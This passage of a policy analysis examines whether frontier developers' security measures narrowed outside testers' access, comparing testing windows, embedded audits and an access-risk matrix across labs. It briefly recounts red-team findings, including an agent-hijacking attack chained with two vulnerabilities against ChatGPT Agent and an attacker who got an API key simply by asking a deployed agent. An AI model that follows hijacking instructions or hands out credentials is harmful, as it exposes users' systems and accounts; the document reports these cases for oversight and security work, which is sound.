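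Developers have not always been so careful about containment. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios he was asked to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer dismissed his concern, saying its model could find new flaws on the open internet. Canal did not name the company, and his is the only account. But a developer that suggested this would have a weak case for citing containment when it refuses a tester.

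Confidentiality is a better reason for some limits than for others. Removing details of how a model was trained would keep them from competitors. Capping quotations from the models' reasoning at 30 is harder to defend, because the investigators could paraphrase other passages, and a few dozen more excerpts would be far too few to train another model to imitate these ones. A competitor might still learn something from particular passages, but OpenAI could have removed those individually.

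OpenAI's right to approve METR's whole text also went further than confidentiality required, because a right to remove secrets would have been enough. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since it told Reuters that it was not seeking approval of evaluators' full reports.

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The purpose of this rule is uncertain. It could prevent a leak or stop Apollo from repeating an engineer's mistake. It could also keep an accurate but unwelcome remark out of the report, whether or not the remark contains a secret. The rule is harder to abuse because Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

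Cost is a believable reason to limit staff support but a weak reason to refuse all access. Anthropic shared Claude 2 with METR in the first half of 2023, so it had already allowed testing before release at least once, on a smaller scale, when Clark called such testing "very difficult to implement" in 2024. By 2026 OpenAI was giving METR an unguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, the kind of access AI Lab Watch had said should be easy to provide.

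METR's finances have also improved. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. An organisation with that much funding could pay for some of the computing its tests require, though it can't supply the developer's engineers.

### Did the limit give way under pressure?

OpenAI soon extended the Hugging Face investigators' visit from two days to six, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. All six days took place on OpenAI's premises, so security is unlikely to have required the two-day limit, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Limited staff time or an underestimate of the work would explain the original plan just as well.

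Anthropic was reportedly still seeking strict editorial control in its talks with METR ten days before it announced terms that let METR dispute redactions publicly. Anthropic partly disputes that report. If the report is right about the talks, the company quickly decided that it could protect its secrets with a narrower rule.

The Frontier Risk Report is a less dramatic example. According to METR, all four companies accepted looser terms than in earlier evaluations, at least for this project, which they were free to leave.

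A developer that relents may still have had a real concern, because it may have found a safer way to provide the same access. Anthropic let outside cyber tests resume once it had conditions on isolation and monitoring, as one would expect if it had halted them over worries about containment. OpenAI has kept its approved staff list despite strong criticism, but this is weak evidence of a real concern when nobody has said what risk the list addresses. OpenAI also cited a lack of standards for embedded evaluations, in a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio. That might explain a cautious start, but not why assessors need permission to talk to particular engineers.

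### Did the limit follow a launch date?

Pre-release testing ends at launch by definition, so short testing windows always appear to be caused by the release schedule. To judge whether the schedule is the reason, it is more useful to look at what a developer allows the same tester when no launch is approaching.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release on 22 September 2026. In October it announced near-employee access for six METR staff, with no known end date. Because the later arrangement exposes far more of the company's confidential information, distrust of METR is unlikely to explain the ten-day limit in September. The launch schedule is a better explanation, although METR may also have considered ten days enough for the narrow question it was studying.

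OpenAI's record over a longer period supports the same conclusion. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 before its launch in February 2025, whereas Apollo's team of six is to spend four months inside OpenAI with access to code, training data and unreleased checkpoints. Apollo's access creates many more opportunities for a leak than a week of prompting. Part of the difference must be due to pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so this comparison is weaker than the one at Anthropic.

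The halt to Anthropic's cyber tests began on the day the company found signs that its models might have reached the internet, and it did not follow a launch. This timing supports the stated reason. The British institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 did coincide with a launch, but that is weak evidence of a motive, since Anthropic gave no reason and other foreign organisations also lacked the model.

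### Access as a favour

Testers explain these limits more simply by saying that no one can make developers do more. Lawrence Chan made this point when he told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' good side. Developers also describe the arrangement as voluntary, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) does for the company's agreements with the American and British institutes.

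Developers have given no reason for many of the limits, which fits with access being voluntary. A company has to give grounds for rejecting a legally required inspection, but not for limiting a tester to five days of access that it chose to offer. According to AI Lab Watch, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, then seemed to have no special access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for about a year. Apparently, neither company announced a refusal that anyone could contest.

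The White House Accord did not change this much because, as Reuters notes, it does not specify how independent reviews should work. OpenAI's four assessors therefore have four different sets of terms. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the observation is accurate. Some variation is sensible, because a group studying training needs different records from one studying published evaluations, but that doesn't explain why some assessors can apparently talk to staff and others cannot.

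Korbak, the former OpenAI employee who had worked with METR, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". His objection would apply even if everything OpenAI withheld were a real secret, because OpenAI would still choose what job the auditors did.

The testers' explanation, that access is voluntary, explains why a developer can give a tester three days but not why it chooses three instead of twenty. The reason might be a launch date, a shortage of staff or fear of a leak. A law could guarantee testers twenty days whatever the developer's reason. It would do less about embedded access, because a court would still have to decide which secrets the developer could reasonably protect.

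Developers probably give the most access when a test also helps them. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with the American centre to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the centre's experts understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless. The experts then combined these with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the resulting method worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

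OpenAI gained from sharing technical knowledge with outsiders in that case because it learned about flaws it could fix. A developer has less to gain from a test whose most likely effect is to delay a launch, and under a voluntary agreement it can decline to arrange such a test.

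## Do tighter security and narrower access go together?

Tighter security has not consistently come with narrower access. Nobody has published enough about each developer's security to compare them properly. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outside access mostly grew or held steady after security upgrades, apart from interruptions in the summer of 2026. But other pressures were increasing access at the same time, so testers might have received even more without the new controls.

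### Access at eight developers

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared external testing at eight developers, using their documents and survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest window before release | Least restricted version shared | Testers' right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early snapshot; safeguards not stated | After company review |
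| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | No refusal training or filters | After company review, for work before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Not stated; Google's staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | No refusal training or filters | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | No refusal training or filters | Without approval, once the model is out |
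| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No external testing mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

How the companies rank depends on which kind of access matters most. Google gave its testers more time than OpenAI did, but they could only turn off the safety filters, while OpenAI's testers had a more revealing version of the model. OpenAI reported that outside tests of GPT-5 finished after it had begun using the model widely inside the company, whereas xAI and Z.ai said theirs finished before they began using their models that way.

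Much of this is self-reported. xAI named none of its testers, so outsiders can't check its claim to the longest window. OpenAI reported two to three weeks in the survey, but METR says it had four weeks with GPT-5, so the survey answers may be inexact even when a company has no reason to understate the time it gives testers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade, a C+, and xAI got a D-. The risk assessment grade covers six indicators, three of them about internal testing, so xAI's D- doesn't disprove what the company said about its testing window. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

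### What so few companies can show

Comparing access with security would require a similar table for security, and there appears to be none. None of the 2026 index's 37 indicators is specifically for information security. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their defences in some detail, Google has published a general framework, and little is known about security at Meta and xAI. A company that describes its security fully may simply be more open than the others, not more secure.

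If disclosure is a rough guide to security, the table gives some support to the idea that tighter security narrows access. Anthropic has published the most about protecting its weights and had the shortest window, while xAI has disclosed little and reported the longest. DeepSeek and Z.ai fit the idea less well. Both publish their model weights, so neither has to worry much about theft once a model is out. Z.ai reported deep access with no limits on queries, but the indicator lists no external testing at DeepSeek, so a low risk of theft evidently doesn't lead every developer to invite testers in.

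Even a perfect match between tighter security and shorter windows would be weak evidence. Only four of the companies have a figure for their longest window, and chance alone would make their ranking by security the exact reverse of their ranking by window one time in 24. Other differences between the companies could also explain such a match.

However, one case is enough to show that a developer can tighten security and also give outsiders access to its models. In 2025, OpenAI was restricting its own staff to particular projects while giving outsiders a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

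### Before and after each security upgrade

Comparing a developer with its own past removes some of these differences. The table lists the main dated security steps at OpenAI and Anthropic, with the nearest available access figures from before and after each step.

| Security step | Access before | Access after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's project compartments and offline systems, 2024 to mid-2025 | METR: 5 working days with o1-preview | METR: 20 working days with GPT-5 | Rose |
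| Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, May 2025 | METR: about a week's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | British institute: 3 to 6 working days with each of three models; METR: reviews of internal risk reports | Time unclear; information rose |
| Anthropic's second hardening, from April 2026 | METR: three weeks testing internal monitoring | METR: 10 working days with Opus 5.5, then near-employee access | Rose |
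| OpenAI's containment measures, July to August 2026 | Private red teams: 17 working days before GPT-5.6's limited release | Various testers: probably 18 at most before Astra's release; embedded assessors from November | Held, then rose |
| Anthropic's halt and new rules for cyber tests, July to August 2026 | Outside cyber tests, some with internet access | No outside cyber tests for up to 39 days, then isolation by default | Fell, then partly recovered |

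Some of these comparisons are rough. OpenAI had already put o1 behind internal barriers when METR tested o1-preview, so the first row compares an early stage of the security tightening with a later one. The second and fourth rows compare different testers. Only the last row records a loss that followed directly from a security decision.

METR's longest known gap in special access to both companies' models seems to have lasted about a year from mid-2023. This was before most of the tightening. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls much later, and OpenAI's security programme was at most just starting. The security measures in the table therefore probably did not cause the gap.

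METR's *Updates* page lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring, all published after ASL-3 took effect. Four came out after the second hardening began in April 2026, though METR may have received the material for the first of those four before then. Five of the seven are reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, and only one is a test of a model about to launch. METR has therefore gained access mostly to documents and internal systems. The page doesn't list everything METR has published, so these counts are only a rough measure.

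The page lists pre-release evaluations for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but none for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between them under much stricter containment. Astra is perhaps the best candidate for a case in which new security kept a leading private tester from evaluating a model. But there is no known refusal, and METR had staff at OpenAI that August for the Hugging Face inquiry, so it may have had nobody free. SecureBio and Irregular did test Astra before its release.

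### Pressures that moved both

More capable models give developers a reason to tighten security and outsiders a reason to want access. Anthropic hardened its systems partly because of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and the EU lobbied for access to the model. Security and access could therefore increase together even if every new control slowed testers somewhat.

The attack on Hugging Face likewise led OpenAI to tighten containment and invite outside investigators. OpenAI (2026) says it also had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the attack. OpenAI probably would not have invited outsiders to read its agents' transcripts that summer if nothing had gone wrong.

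The White House Accord encouraged outside assessment, but the US government stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos. NDTV reports that this ban was in place by 12 June and ended on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The EU's cybersecurity agency remained without access to Mythos for two months after the ban ended, so the ban can't have been the only obstacle.

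METR's time with OpenAI's models grew fourfold between September 2024 and August 2025, the period least affected by the incidents and the political disputes of 2026, which came later. This is the best single piece of evidence that a developer can tighten security without cutting a tester's time. However, GPT-5 was also a more important launch than o1-preview, and OpenAI may have given METR more time for that reason.

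### When is a security reason binding?

Security is the real constraint on outside access if the developer has no safe way to grant it. If a safe way exists but is expensive or slow, the real constraint is cost or the schedule, even if the developer cites security.

In their access and risk matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access would help someone cause each type of harm. A high rating means the harm would be significantly harder to cause without that access, and a low rating means the access would contribute only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

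| Type of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
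| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings don't account for the likelihood of an attack or for precautions against it. A developer that refused every type of access with a high rating would have to refuse ordinary prompting, which is rated high because it is the main way to find a jailbreak. So a high rating alone can't justify a refusal, and the taskforce did not intend it to. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

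The matrix is more helpful on fine-tuning. It rates the risk of theft from fine-tuning as only medium, lower than for reading a model's internals. The fine-tuning row has another high rating, not shown here, for model manipulation, in which someone alters a model that other people go on to use. A developer can largely avoid this by giving the tester a separate copy to fine-tune and deleting it afterwards. The taskforce's list of precautions has no entry for manipulation, though it includes "sandboxed fine-tuning" under jailbreaks.

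### Four ways to give access safely

*Controlled APIs* are the cheapest option. The developer keeps the weights, issues expiring credentials, and opens only the functions a test needs. Logging would expose the test questions to the developer, and the EU Code asks developers not to store or analyse a tester's inputs and outputs without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google, xAI and Z.ai kept no logs, Anthropic used settings that stored no content, and OpenAI offered the same on request where feasible. These companies gave up a useful protection against misuse, presumably because they thought known testers posed little risk.

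*On-site work* suits documents, source code and model internals. Charnock and colleagues list precautions common in other industries, such as escorts, staff screening and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. OpenAI used escorts and company devices when outsiders tested its monitoring. The arrangement takes up the developer's staff time and may keep testers from using their own tools. It also lets the company they are assessing watch them, which could discourage frank conversations with its engineers.

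*Secure enclaves* are sealed-off parts of a computer's hardware that protect code and data even from the machine's operator. A developer could load the weights and a tester could load its analysis, and in principle neither would see what the other loaded. Only an agreed result would come out. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time, and that enclaves need to become more efficient at large computations. Enclaves also suit exploratory research poorly, because someone looking for an unknown pattern in a model's activations can't say in advance which result should come out.

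*Vetting* makes the other methods safer. Hurel and colleagues suggest screening testers' staff and assessing an organisation's security before it gets access. They make the developer responsible for every technical precaution they list, and have it share the contracts and most of the procedures with the testers. The developer would therefore pay for much of the protection, but a new testing group might find its smaller share harder to afford.

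### How secure is a good tester?

METR has put in place the kind of protections that developers ask for. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. METR checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains them with mock questioning. Most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, and it has its security tested and audited at least once a year.

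Even so, METR considered its two security incidents of 2026 near-misses. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that stopped working without warning. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and got it (METR, 2026). Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because it often runs huge evaluations, and nobody was tracking usage because the credits were free. Testers have good reasons to want higher usage limits, but heavy legitimate use also makes theft harder to spot.

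METR's internal barriers worked in that case, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models that the thief could use. They worked less well in May, when attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems. A faulty query tool could have exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data, in which someone had accidentally included outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

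Expiring keys, alerts for unusual spending and stricter separation of data would reduce the danger of such breaches without shortening a test or hiding a model's reasoning. METR has since adopted versions of all three.

### Which limits were binding?

Security probably did not require most of the limits on testing time and model versions. Letting a tester keep API access to a helpful-only model for another two weeks adds some risk, but the developer can control that risk as before. The same goes for fine-tuning, where the main difficulty is setting up separate copies of the model and checking what testers do with them.

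The answer is less clear for access to internals. Enclaves weren't ready, and sending large amounts of internal data to outside computers could have helped someone reconstruct the model. But developers could have invited researchers in, as OpenAI agreed to do with Goodfire in November 2026. Unless the technology changed in the meantime, OpenAI could probably have made a similar arrangement earlier, though it would have taken some staff time.

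Cyber tests with internet access are the clearest case in which a lab had to restrict outside testing. When Anthropic stopped outside tests in July 2026, it didn't yet know which test environments were sound, so it couldn't safely continue testing. The need for the restriction lessened as Anthropic and its partners checked those environments.

Design secrets raise another problem, because a developer can't make a tester forget how a model works. A contract can forbid testers from passing the information on, but it can't guarantee that they won't use it unconsciously at another lab. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim mathematically without revealing the data behind it. These might eventually confirm some facts about training, but for now a developer that wants to keep its architecture secret has few alternatives to withholding it.

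### The case that security has narrowed scrutiny

The losses of access that can be dated may understate the problem, since tighter weight security can also make a lab's long-standing refusal to grant access permanent. Access has also grown mainly for a few trusted groups. METR can hire a security lead and an outside security firm, but a university team probably can't, and newer safeguards may block research the team used to do through an ordinary account. More scrutiny by METR doesn't make up for that if the university team would have asked different questions.

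Testers' own confidentiality rules may hide further losses of access. METR warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information "by exclusion". The rule is sensible because ruling out one model helps a listener guess which one METR is testing. But it also means a METR researcher who couldn't get access to a model would usually not say so. One would therefore expect few public complaints whether refusals were rare or common.

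This argument is most convincing when applied to research on model internals, cyber tests on the live internet and access for researchers without an agreement. It is less convincing as a reason for short testing windows, because extra days with an API add little risk.

### The case that it has not

Outsiders got their deepest access after labs had introduced their tightest security. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to four companies' internal models and non-public information as "unprecedented". That pilot ran in February and March 2026, long after ASL-3 took effect. Later that year, METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and OpenAI agreed to show outsiders its training records. If fear of theft or leaks had been the main obstacle, we would expect developers to have opened these systems last, or not at all.

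Good security may even have made it easier to let outside testers in, because a company that can monitor visitors and cancel their access has less to fear from them. On this view, some developers kept testers out in 2023 partly because they had no safe way to admit them, and the new controls gave them one. That is plausible for embedded evaluators, but there is no direct evidence that a developer admitted anyone because its security had improved. Public pressure after the summer's incidents explains the timing at least as well.

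The case is strongest for established testers and includes little evidence about the academics and small groups who never got as far as negotiating terms.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most helpful evidence would be a record of testers' requests, showing what each tester asked for, what the developer refused and why, and whether they discussed a safer way to do the same work. If developers usually refused escorted visits as well as remote access, security would look like a poor explanation for the refusals. If they usually offered a visit and testers declined because of the cost, the two sides would have a practical problem to solve. Transluce has promised to publish such a record for its pilot at OpenAI, though it will cover only one tester over six weeks.

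Better-timed comparisons would help too. Ideally, the same tester would evaluate one minor model update shortly before a new control and another shortly after it, with no scandal in between. The tester would log the days it lost to vetting, waiting for approvals and repairs to its test environment, so that those days would be visible even if the launch date was later.

Researchers could also watch whether developers grant more access as secure methods improve. If weight security is the obstacle, developers should start allowing work on a frontier model's internals fairly soon after enclaves become fast enough for it, even in a year without incidents or political pressure. If they still refuse, weight security would no longer explain the refusal.
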